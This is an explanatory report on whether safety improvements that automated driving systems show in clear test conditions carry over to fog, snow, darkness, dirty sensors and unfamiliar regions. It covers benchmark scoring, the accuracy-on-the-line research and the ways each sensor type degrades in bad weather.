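# Why safety gains measured in clean driving conditions may not carry over to degraded ones

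## Driving systems, test conditions and scores

An automated driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle using data from cameras and other sensors. Developers build most current systems with machine learning. They train a model on recordings of driving, then score it on further recordings or in a simulator before letting it drive on public roads. Most of the recordings show clear weather, intact roads and familiar regions. Cars also have to drive in fog, after dark, with a dirty lens, past worn lane markings and in other countries. A score from clear weather is not enough to show how a system will behave in those conditions.

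*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a study by two NVIDIA researchers, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with ten billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded drives. The model uses camera images and the car's recent motion to compute a path for the next 6.4 seconds, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart. It also writes a short explanation, for instance that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. On the clear recordings, its paths were on average 2.00 metres from the path the recorded car took, compared with 6.32 metres for a crude rule that continues straight ahead at the present speed. The researchers then repeated the drives with artificial fog in every camera view, once as a light haze with about 500 metres of visibility and once as a dense fog with about 100 metres.

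Artificial fog of this sort is a corruption, an artificial change to sensor data at a set severity. As Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain in *When and How Severely* (2026), a companion study of the same drives, the fog alters only the pixels and leaves the record of the car's position unchanged. Helpfully, the street, the traffic and the reference path are also identical in both runs. The method loses some realism, however, because the researchers corrupted each frame separately, whereas real fog persists from one moment to the next. The recorded car would also probably have gone more slowly on a real foggy morning. A planner that sensibly slowed down in the artificial fog would therefore depart from the recorded path and score worse.

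### Perception, planning and three ways to build a system

Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the lanes run, which objects are vehicles or pedestrians, and how fast they are moving. Planning uses that description to choose a path and a speed. A controller then converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The European Commission's type-approval regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), groups perceiving the surroundings and planning manoeuvres under one "tactical function", and reserves "operational function" for the small corrections that keep a car in its lane and at a proper distance. For testing, separating perception from planning is more useful, because one can fail while the other works. A system may miss a pedestrian on the far pavement and still choose the right path, or detect every vehicle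 at a junction and still pull out in front of one.

Engineers have traditionally built perception and planning as separate modules, often with another module in between that predicts how other road users will move. In a modular system, each part has its own objective, so engineers can test it alone and trace a failure to it. But Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that errors pass from one module to the next, and noise in perception grows as later modules build on it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may do well on its own score while that score has little to do with the quality of the plan.

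An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a learned model that developers train for the final output, a path or a set of control commands. In early versions, a neural network went straight from the camera image to a steering angle. Many systems now called end-to-end still contain a top-down map of the surroundings, a list of objects or a grid of occupied space. Guan and colleagues argue that the term still applies because training couples all these parts to the driving result. Evaluators can therefore often score the perception inside such a system, but finding the cause of a failure is harder. Joint training also allows shortcuts. A model may come to rely on the car's own speed and route and make little use of the images. Its performance would then drop little in fog, but only because it hardly depended on the images in the first place.

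A vision-language-action model, or VLA, has at its core a large network that developers have trained on images and text. Hu and colleagues write the design as

a = H(F(x))

where x stands for the inputs: camera images, sometimes laser-scanner data, a text instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's speed and acceleration. F is the vision-language network, which condenses the inputs into an internal representation, and H is the component that turns this representation into an action a. The action may be a row of path points, a steering and braking command, or text. In some VLAs the language network produces the action itself. In others it deliberates slowly and passes guidance to a fast separate planner, which computes the path and can enforce physical and safety limits. The explanations that many VLAs write give a tester something further to compare between a clear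 run and a foggy one. They are no measure of driving, however, and Guan and colleagues warn that a model with persuasive explanations and weak paths is not a better driver.

### Clean conditions, degraded conditions and the design domain

A clean test condition is close to the data used to build the system, with a clear view, working sensors, an intact road scene and a familiar region. In a degraded condition, the view, the sensors or the road scene is worse. Distribution shift is a broader term for any systematic difference between a system's training data and the data it later encounters.

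Three kinds of change need separate treatment. First, fog, rain, darkness, glare or dirt on the lens may reduce what the sensors record, so the software receives less information about an unchanged street. Second, the road scene itself may be altered or badly maintained: lane markings have worn away, roadworks divert the traffic, or somebody has put a sticker on a stop sign. The camera can still record a sharp picture, but the software has difficulty interpreting it. Third, the system may be used in a different region, where the signs, markings, vehicles and driving habits can be in perfect order and still be unlike anything in the training data. A change of region is therefore a distribution shift but not a degradation.

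The possible remedies depend on the kind of problem. Recordings from another country can teach a model that country's signs, but no amount of recordings can reveal a pedestrian whom fog has hidden completely, so the car must slow down or use another sensor. Degradation and distribution shift also don't always occur together. If a developer trained a system on thousands of hours of fog, fog would no longer be much of a distribution shift for that system, but it would still be a degraded condition. One condition can also cause more than one kind of problem, as when snow covers both the lens and the lane markings.

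Distribution shift can occur even in perfect weather. Developers commonly train planners to imitate recorded human driving, and human drivers rarely stray towards the kerb. When a planner makes a small mistake, it puts the car in a position that is rare in the training data, where another mistake is more likely. Guan and colleagues describe how these errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

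A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its manufacturer means it to operate. The usual definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering standard SAE J3016, covers limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in a glossary of standards, gives two examples. One is a feature for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic, with fair weather, good lane markings and no construction. The other is a driverless vehicle that keeps to a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Together, these conditions exclude all three kinds of change.

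The manufacturer declares the domain, but distribution shift depends on the data, so a system can encounter shift without leaving its domain. For example, the domain may include fog although the training data contain little of it. If the domain excludes fog, guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to detect that the defined conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. An evaluator therefore has to know the domain before deciding whether a pass in a fog test means good driving or a timely stop. Even a precise domain leaves much unspecified, because nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out.

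### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The fog experiment with Alpamayo R1 is an open-loop test. In each trial, the model receives images and plans a path once, and the researchers compare that path with recorded driving. The plan does not move the car, so the test cannot show whether the planner would recover from its own mistakes or add to them. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, and they can use real camera images. They also suit models that plan too slowly for the road; Alpamayo R1 needed 8 to 15 seconds for each plan on the hardware that Priyadershi and Frtunikj used.

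In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions change what happens next. Bench2Drive, which runs in the driving simulator CARLA, has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 kinds of traffic situation (*ORION*, 2025). The system steers a simulated car, the simulator draws the view from the new position, and other vehicles react. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the purpose as measuring how successive decisions affect later observations and safety. If fog makes a planner drift towards the kerb, the next image comes from nearer the kerb, and the planner either corrects the drift or makes it worse. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of testing takes hours of computing for each model and that results vary between runs. The images are also computer-generated,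 so a fog test in CARLA simulates both the fog and the street.

The NAVSIM benchmark falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. A planner receives real sensor data once and outputs a four-second path. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while all other traffic repeats its recorded motion, regardless of what the car does. *NAVSIM* (2024) calls this non-reactive simulation. It can detect collisions, which comparing paths alone cannot. But the planner receives no new sensor data along the way, so the method leaves out long-term interaction and compounding errors, as *BLUE* (2026) notes. Wang and colleagues classify NAVSIM as an open-loop test.

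### The scores

Researchers usually score perception by detection precision, the share of reported objects that are really there. They mostly give it as average precision (AP), which averages precision over looser and stricter settings, so a detector cannot score well by reporting only the most obvious objects.

Displacement error is the distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj average it over all the points of the path:

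ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖planned position at step t − recorded position at step t‖

with T = 64 in their test. The recorded path serves as the only right answer, so a safe path that happens to differ from it scores badly. Collision rate is the share of test cases in which the car, or its planned path, runs into something, and *ORION* reports it beside displacement error as an open-loop score.

Closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive yield a driving score from 0 to 100. For each route, testers multiply the percentage completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then average the results over all routes. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for any other collision, and 0.70 for running a red light, driving too slowly or exceeding the time limit. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light gets 100 × 0.60 ×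 0.70 = 42. A car that finishes after hitting one pedestrian gets 50, the same as a car that covers half its route without an infraction. The average score therefore does not separate points lost to danger from points lost to delay, which matters in fog, where a careful system may drive very slowly. Some published results, as Wang and colleagues explain, leave the factor for slow driving out of the driving score and report speed separately, so those scores are higher.

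Wang and colleagues define success rate as the share of routes that a system completes without any infraction, but *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* counts only safety-critical infractions against the rate.

The NAVSIM score, PDMS, is short for Predictive Driver Model Score and combines safety, progress and comfort:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

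NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car would hit another vehicle within a set time at its current speed and heading, and C depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits. A comfortable plan that keeps its distance and makes 80 per cent of the attainable progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. The same plan would score 0 if it took the car out of the drivable area. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

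### The question

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft relied on a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The draft set no single performance figure for manufacturers to reach. Making a safety case means inferring how safe a vehicle will be on the road from test results, many of which will come from clean conditions.

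Let A be the old version of a driving system and B the new one. Let C be a version's score in the clean condition and D its score on a comparable test in fog, on altered roads or in another country, with higher numbers better in both. If the clean gain, C(B) − C(A), is positive, the degraded gain, D(B) − D(A), might be similar, much smaller, zero or negative. Only measurements across many systems can establish how closely the two kinds of score move together, and the relationship may differ between fog and foreign roads, or between detection precision and collisions. Even when D(B) exceeds D(A), it may still be too low for the car to drive in the degraded condition.

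## Does a better clean score predict a better degraded score?

People who say that safety gains do not carry over from clean to degraded conditions can mean three different things. Suppose three driving systems have these scores out of 100:

| System | Clean score | Degraded score | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 95 | 62 | 33 |
| C | 95 | 57 | 38 |

The robustness gap is a system's score in the clean condition minus its score on a shifted test. A shifted test is a test set or route that differs from the training data in a known way.

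The weakest claim is that the degraded score is lower than the clean one. This is true of all three systems, so it does not help anyone choose between them. A stronger claim is that the robustness gap widens as systems improve. The gap grows from 30 points for A to 33 for B, but only because the clean score rises faster than the degraded one. B is better in both conditions, and anyone who has to travel through fog should prefer it to A. Evaluators should worry most about the third claim, that the degraded score stays flat or falls as the clean score rises. This happens between A and C, where the clean score rises five points and the degraded score falls three.

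Clean scores alone cannot separate B from C, and gaps alone would make A look like the best of the three. B makes half as many errors as A in the clean condition, 5 in 100 instead of 10, but almost as many in the degraded condition, 38 instead of 40. A developer who advertised B as making "half the errors" would therefore be badly wrong about fog.

### The optimistic argument

An optimist can accept that fog lowers every score and still argue that work on the clean score is work on the degraded score too. The argument needs four premises:

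1. Across a wide range of models, the score on a shifted test rises steadily with the clean score.
2. The conditions that a car will meet, such as fog or worn lane markings, are shifts for which this relationship holds.
3. The new system resembles the models that established the relationship, both in its training method and in its training data.
4. No important group of cases gets worse while the average score on the shifted test improves.

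If all four are true, a developer who raises the clean score can expect the degraded score to follow, though perhaps by much less.

The best evidence for the steady relationship comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. The study tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted distribution, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. The tasks included recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger ones (ImageNet), classifying satellite images from later years, and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs from new places.

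On most of these shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images and 0.990 for 790 models on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog. Training a model for longer, giving it more data of the same kind or changing its size moved it along the line but not off it. Shifted scores were generally lower than clean ones, but the model that did better in the clean condition nearly always did better on the shifted test too.

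The lines are straight only after the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, rescales the accuracies. It replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. The same gain in accuracy therefore produces a larger change in the transformed value near the top of the scale.

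### Why a straight line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory. Imagine two classes of data, labelled +1 and −1. Each example is a list of d numbers, scattered around a centre μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ  and  σ′ = γσ

The factor α changes the strength of the useful signal, γ changes the amount of noise, and β sets how far the data move in a random direction Δ. Now take a linear classifier, which multiplies the d numbers by weights θ, adds them up and goes by the sign of the sum. Its two accuracies obey

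Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

The last term depends on how closely the random direction lines up with the classifier's weights. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this term shrinks as 1/√d and leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 97.7 per cent falls from 2 to 1.4 on the probit scale, which corresponds to a degraded accuracy of 91.9 per cent. One with a clean accuracy of 84.1 per cent falls from 1 to 0.7, or 75.8 per cent.

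Real images don't follow Gaussian distributions, and the theory is more useful for identifying what could move models off the line. Most importantly, the shift must be independent of the classifier. Someone who designs a sticker to defeat a particular sign detector chooses Δ to suit that detector, and the relationship can then fail. Extra training data that contain information about the shift can lift a model above the line. If the noise changes its pattern across the d numbers instead of only growing, classifiers with equal clean scores may have quite different degraded scores.

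### Effective robustness

A model above the line has gained something that its clean score does not explain. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2020, effective robustness, which Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, define for a model f as

ρ(f) = shifted score of f − β(clean score of f)

Here β is no longer the β of the Gaussian theory but a baseline function, which researchers fit to the scores of many ordinary models. They usually fit a straight line after applying the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), a close relative of the probit:

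logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

Suppose a fit to ordinary driving systems gave w = 0.5 and b = −0.7. The baseline would then predict a degraded score of about 60 for a clean score of 90, and about 68 for a clean score of 95. System A has an effective robustness of 0, B has 62 − 68 = −6, and C has −11. B therefore scores higher than A in both conditions, but lower in fog than the baseline predicts from its clean score. A fourth system with scores of 80 and 55 would have an effective robustness of about +5, although it scores lower than A in both conditions. Effective robustness can show whether a training technique adds robustness beyond what normally comes with a better clean score, but it is a poor guide to which car to put on the road.

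### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported shifts in which clean and shifted scores did not follow a clear line. When they added independent Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² dropped to 0.44. When they instead added noise with the same covariance as the photographs, so that it varied across the image in the same pattern, R² rose to 0.93. The theory predicts this difference. A good fit for fog therefore does not guarantee a good fit for a noisy image sensor, and an evaluator would have to establish the relationship separately for each kind of degradation.

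Their most striking exception was Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue, some of it containing tumours. The models were trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from a new one, where the staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on slides from the original hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, the level of chance, to 95 per cent on slides from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, but heavily altering the training images (data augmentation) reduced it a good deal.

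This is called underspecification. The training data and the clean test don't determine which of many possible solutions a model has learned. Suppose two detectors each find 95 per cent of the cars in daylight recordings, one by their outlines and the other mainly by the dark shadow underneath. On sunny roads the two cues nearly always occur together, so the detectors can't be distinguished by their clean scores. Under an overcast sky, only the detector that uses outlines still works. Systems B and C in the opening example could differ in this way. Underspecification is present to some degree on every shifted test, and the scatter around the line measures how much it matters. It hardly mattered on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, but on Camelyon17 it made the clean score nearly useless for choosing a model.

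A higher clean score can even predict a lower degraded one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region, and gave many of the images wrong labels. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The correlation was positive when the labels were correct, and weaker but still positive when the networks did not fully memorise the wrong labels.

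To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use something that sets that image apart, often an irrelevant detail, which Sanyal and colleagues call a nuisance feature. Small weights on many nuisance features do little harm on clean test data, but the small errors add up when a shift moves many of these features in an unfavourable direction. Sanyal and colleagues prove for a linear classifier that, under certain conditions on its weights and margins, the probability of an error is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses. More data can make the problem worse, because a fixed rate of labelling errors yields more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations, larger datasets raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift whenever the labels were noisy.

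This weakens the finding that more data merely move a model along the line, which holds when the added data are of good quality. A developer who enlarges a driving dataset with carelessly labelled examples cannot assume the same. However, the reversal in these experiments also needed a misleading correlation and complete memorisation, and many training methods stop before memorisation is complete.

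### Averages that conceal a loss

More recent work has challenged the assumption that the average score represents performance across the whole test. Suppose the degraded test used to score systems A and B has 80 images with light haze and 20 with dense fog. A gets 56 of the hazy images and 4 of the foggy ones right, for a score of 60. B gets 60 and 2 right, for a score of 62. B has the higher degraded score even though it gets half as many dense-fog images right as A.

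Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases in standard benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and wrote a program to find the group of shifted-test images on which clean and shifted accuracy were most negatively correlated. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test and −0.60 within a group of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total. On wildlife camera images, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 within a group of about 1,000 images, roughly a sixth of the total. Images in that group tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras.

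A search like this is bound to find some group with a negative correlation by chance, so the team chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on another. It stayed negative, though weaker, even when the two sets had different kinds of architecture. In random groups, the correlation was positive. The most frequently misclassified images showed hardly any correlation, so the selected groups were not simply the hardest images. Not every dataset contained a large group of this kind. In one collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, it made up about 6 per cent of the test set. Still, an average over all "night" or "rain" recordings could easily hide a group on which the newer system is worse.

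These researchers favour the explanation that models rely on shortcuts, or spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that sees cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and comes to treat any animal on grass as a cow. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a shifted test can expose a shortcut only if the shift breaks it. They think most leading benchmarks leave harmful shortcuts intact, which is why the scores correlate so closely. Similarly, testing the shadow-based car detector in a second sunny city would not reveal its reliance on shadows.

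*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers raised the share of trucks in their data that were white from 75 to 90 per cent.

Accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2 per cent, but average precision for trucks on a test set without the colour bias fell by 21 per cent. The detector had learned to rely on the colour so, like system C, it appeared to improve when it had actually got worse.

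### Large pretrained models

Much of the early evidence comes from models trained on a single dataset. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a vast collection of images and text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for their specific task. Vision-language-action models for driving are built this way.

Andreassen and colleagues followed pretrained image classifiers through fine-tuning. Partway through, the models rose well above the line, and at their peak they correctly classified about 10 per cent of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong. Most of this effective robustness had gone by the end, although some remained on two of the shifted tests. Clean and shifted accuracy both rose throughout, so the fine-tuned model, like system B, was better in both conditions, but it had lost most of the advantage that pretraining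 gave it. If driving models behave in the same way, fine-tuning on clear-weather recordings could make them lose part of what they learned from more varied images. This is a conjecture, since the experiments involved only image classifiers.

Models with different training data are also harder to compare, because one model's clean test may be another's shifted test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group seemed more robust when the clean test came from the other group's training data, because its low clean score lowered the shifted score predicted for it. When Shi and colleagues predicted the shifted score from both clean tests at once, most of the apparent advantage disappeared.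 In a similar comparison on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the effective robustness of ImageNet models, meaning the margin by which they exceeded their predicted score, fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. Two manufacturers that collect data in different cities would face the same problem if an evaluator used one company's home city as the clean condition for both.

In the aggregation study, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) also tested vision-language models that had received no training for the specific task. Even on the groups of images selected to reverse the trend, clean and shifted accuracy were positively correlated, at between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise finds that standard shifted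 tests are too easy for large models, possibly because pretraining included the test images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether recent gains on such tests come partly from better fine-tuning methods or only from stronger pretraining.

### Evidence from driving

*Pseudo-labeling for Scalable 3D Object Detection* (Caine, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021), an early driving study, suggests that better clean scores do predict better degraded ones. It tested detectors on laser-scanner recordings from three home cities (San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix) and from Kirkland, a rainier city used as the shifted test. Detectors that scored higher in the home cities also scored higher in Kirkland, and the relationship was almost linear. In one comparison, a new training method raised average precision for vehicles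 from 49.1 to 58.9 at home and from 26.1 to 37.2 in Kirkland. For pedestrians, it rose from 53.4 to 64.6 at home and from 14.5 to 27.1 in Kirkland. The gains were slightly larger in Kirkland than at home. However, the method trains one model on recordings labelled by another, and some of those recordings came from Kirkland, so part of the gain there came from exposure to the new city rather than from better performance at home.

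*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) measures how artificial corruptions affect 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road or person. It uses each model's worst score across a range of corruptions. The detectors were tested on everyday photographs, and their clean and worst-case scores were strongly correlated. But the worst-case scores were very low, partly because the detectors failed almost completely under some kinds of motion blur and fog. These scores had also improved more slowly over the years than the clean scores. Models built on transformers, a newer type of network, generally held up better than those built on older convolutional networks. Architecture therefore seems to matter more here than it did in the 2021 experiments, and an evaluator would want to know more than a model's clean score.

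Driving systems with several sensors provide a real counterpart to systems A, B and C. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested models that combine cameras with a laser scanner under 16 corruptions, including fog, snow and sensor failures, each at three severities. Four of the models draw a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car. For each one, the researchers report the clean score and the average share of it that survives corruption. Multiplying the two gives the average corrupted score:

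| Map-building model | Clean score | Share retained | Average corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 62.5 | 55.9% | 34.9 |
| MBFusion | 66.1 | 50.8% | 33.6 |
| GeMap | 66.5 | 55.3% | 36.7 |
| HIMap | 74.3 | 50.3% | 37.4 |

Compared with MapTR, HIMap scores 11.8 points higher in the clean condition and 2.5 higher under corruption. Like system B, it is better in both conditions but has a much wider gap between them. MBFusion, like system C, is better in the clean condition, by 3.6 points, and worse under corruption, by 1.3. Among the six object detectors in the same study, Is-Fusion had the highest clean score, 74.0 to CMT's 72.9, but CMT scored higher under corruption, 49.0 to 46.0.

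Liu and colleagues conclude that the detectors' robustness does not correlate strongly with their clean scores. But they measure robustness as the share of the clean score retained under corruption, which can fall while the corrupted score rises, as it does from MapTR to HIMap. The six detectors' clean scores also span only five points, too narrow a range to reveal much of a trend. The figures do show that a clean gain of a few points, the usual advance from one model to the next, does not guarantee any gain under corruption. The average corrupted score weights all 16 corruptions equally, regardless of how often a car would encounter them. It also covers only perception, whereas the Fail2Drive benchmark measures how planners rank on altered scenes.

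A car that drives badly in fog may still be safe if it detects that it has left its operational design domain and stops. Higher clean accuracy does not reliably improve this detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares how well various detection methods flag unfamiliar inputs when applied to different image classifiers. Detection improved somewhat with clean accuracy up to about 76 per cent, the level of a widely used network with standard training (rank correlation 0.38). Beyond that level, detection got worse on average as accuracy rose. The results varied considerably with the training method and the detection method, so a developer who changes the classifier would have to test detection again.

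## How weather, darkness and dirty sensors damage perception

Driving systems observe the road with cameras, lidar, radar or a combination of these. A camera records the light that reaches it. Lidar sends out pulses of near-infrared laser light and times their echoes to measure distance, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does much the same with radio waves but produces a far coarser picture. Fog, snow, darkness and dirt affect these sensors differently, so the same conditions can disable one car's perception and hardly change another's.

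### Fog

Droplets of fog do two things to a camera image. They scatter some of an object's light away from the lens, and they scatter daylight from all around into it, which lays a pale veil over the scene. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, adds the two effects together. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) gives it as

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

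J is the brightness of a point in clear air, I is the brightness the camera records, and A is the brightness of the fog. The share of light that gets through, t, depends on the distance d and the density of the fog, β.

Suppose a car and the road surface beside it are equally far away and have clear-air brightnesses J₁ and J₂. The veil adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out of the difference between them:

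I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂) × t

Contrast therefore shrinks exponentially with distance. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β. In a fog with β = 0.03 per metre, visibility is 100 metres. About 55 per cent of the contrast survives at 20 metres, 22 per cent at 50 metres and 5 per cent at 100 metres. If the car differs from the road by 60 brightness levels out of 255 in clear air, it differs by 13 levels at 50 metres and by only 3 at 100. Fog officially begins when visibility drops below one kilometre. At that threshold, the same car would still differ by about 52 levels at 50 metres, so a test result for "fog" is hard to interpret without the visibility.

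The equation assumes that the fog is uniform and that the ambient light is the same everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that the assumption about light generally holds only by day. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) says that the equation doesn't apply to rain or snow, because drops and flakes are unevenly spread and keep moving.

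A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) models the strength of the echo as proportional to e^(−2αR), where R is the distance and α corresponds to β. In the fog with 100 metres of visibility, the echo from a car 50 metres away has 5 per cent of its clear-air strength. Droplets close to the sensor also send back echoes. If these are stronger than the echo from the car, the lidar records a point in the fog instead of one on the car.

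Fog hardly affects radar. The waves of a 77-gigahertz car radar are about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass the droplets almost undisturbed. Lidar wavelengths are close to the size of the droplets, so fog scatters lidar light strongly.

### Rain, snow and wet roads

Raindrops and snowflakes can each return an echo, which a lidar may record as a solid point. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes dense curtains of these false points in rain and fog. A common filter deletes points with few neighbours, but it misses the curtains because their points have many. Filtering by echo strength works better, since drops and flakes reflect weakly. Rain can also remove real points. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that a pulse loses energy when it hits a wet surface such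 as a road, and if the echo is too weak to register, that patch is missing from the scan.

*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five lidar detectors on winter recordings from Michigan and from a Canadian dataset, and found that they detected cars more reliably as the snowfall grew heavier. Falling snow made up as much as 28 per cent of the points in a Michigan scan, and about 9 per cent on average. Filtering out the snow points raised average precision by 6.72 per cent on the Michigan recordings and hardly changed it on the Canadian ones, but in both places scores were still higher in heavier snowfall.

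Detection was better in the heavy-snow recordings because the cars in them returned more lidar points. On the Michigan recordings, a car's point count and distance largely determined whether a detector found it, and the amount of snowfall had almost no influence. Yang and Bos suspect that a layer of snow makes a car slightly larger and turns its shiny paint into a matt surface that reflects light in all directions, but they have not yet tested this. The filtering experiment on the Michigan recordings shows that falling snow did harm detection, but something else in the same scenes more than made up for it. An evaluator who sorted the results by snowfall alone could conclude that snow is good for perception. The study also covers only cars, and snow hides lane markings even if it makes cars easier to detect.

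### Darkness, glare and dirt

At night a camera collects little light, so random noise makes up more of the signal and detail disappears from the darker parts of the image. Lidar and radar emit their own light and radio waves, so they work about as well at night as they do by day.

Glare from the sun or a headlight can push a whole region of a camera image to the maximum pixel value, usually 255. The differences within that region are then lost, and no later processing of that image can recover them. Strong sunlight can also add noise to lidar points in the direction of the sun.

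Dirt on a lens blurs or hides the same part of every frame. Dust and insects on a lidar block some of its beams, and Kong and colleagues note that the gaps usually remain until somebody cleans the sensor. When a camera fails, the system loses an entire direction of view.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast with distance | Loses distant points, gains false near ones | Almost unaffected |
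| Rain and snow | Drops and flakes hide parts of the scene | Gains false points, loses wet road surface | Mostly works, but with coarse detail |
| Darkness | Noisy, little detail | Works | Works |
| Glare | Bright areas lose all detail | Some noise towards the sun | Works |
| Dirt | Part of the view is missing | Some beams are missing | Works if it is clean itself |

### Which corruptions cost most

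Most large studies of how weather, darkness and dirty sensors affect perception run published models on artificially corrupted recordings. Newer models outperform many of those tested in the studies from 2021 to 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the patterns in them are still useful.

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, built the broadest of these tests, with 27 corruptions at five severities. Besides weather, they simulated noisy sensors, motion, deformed objects and sensors that had slipped out of alignment. They tested 24 detectors on three driving datasets. These are some of their results on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, in mean average precision:

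| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Fog | Snow | Motion-correction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 32.8 | 5.7 | not applicable |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 43.8 | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.4 | 53.7 | 63.3 | 9.0 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 54.1 | 62.8 | 27.6 |

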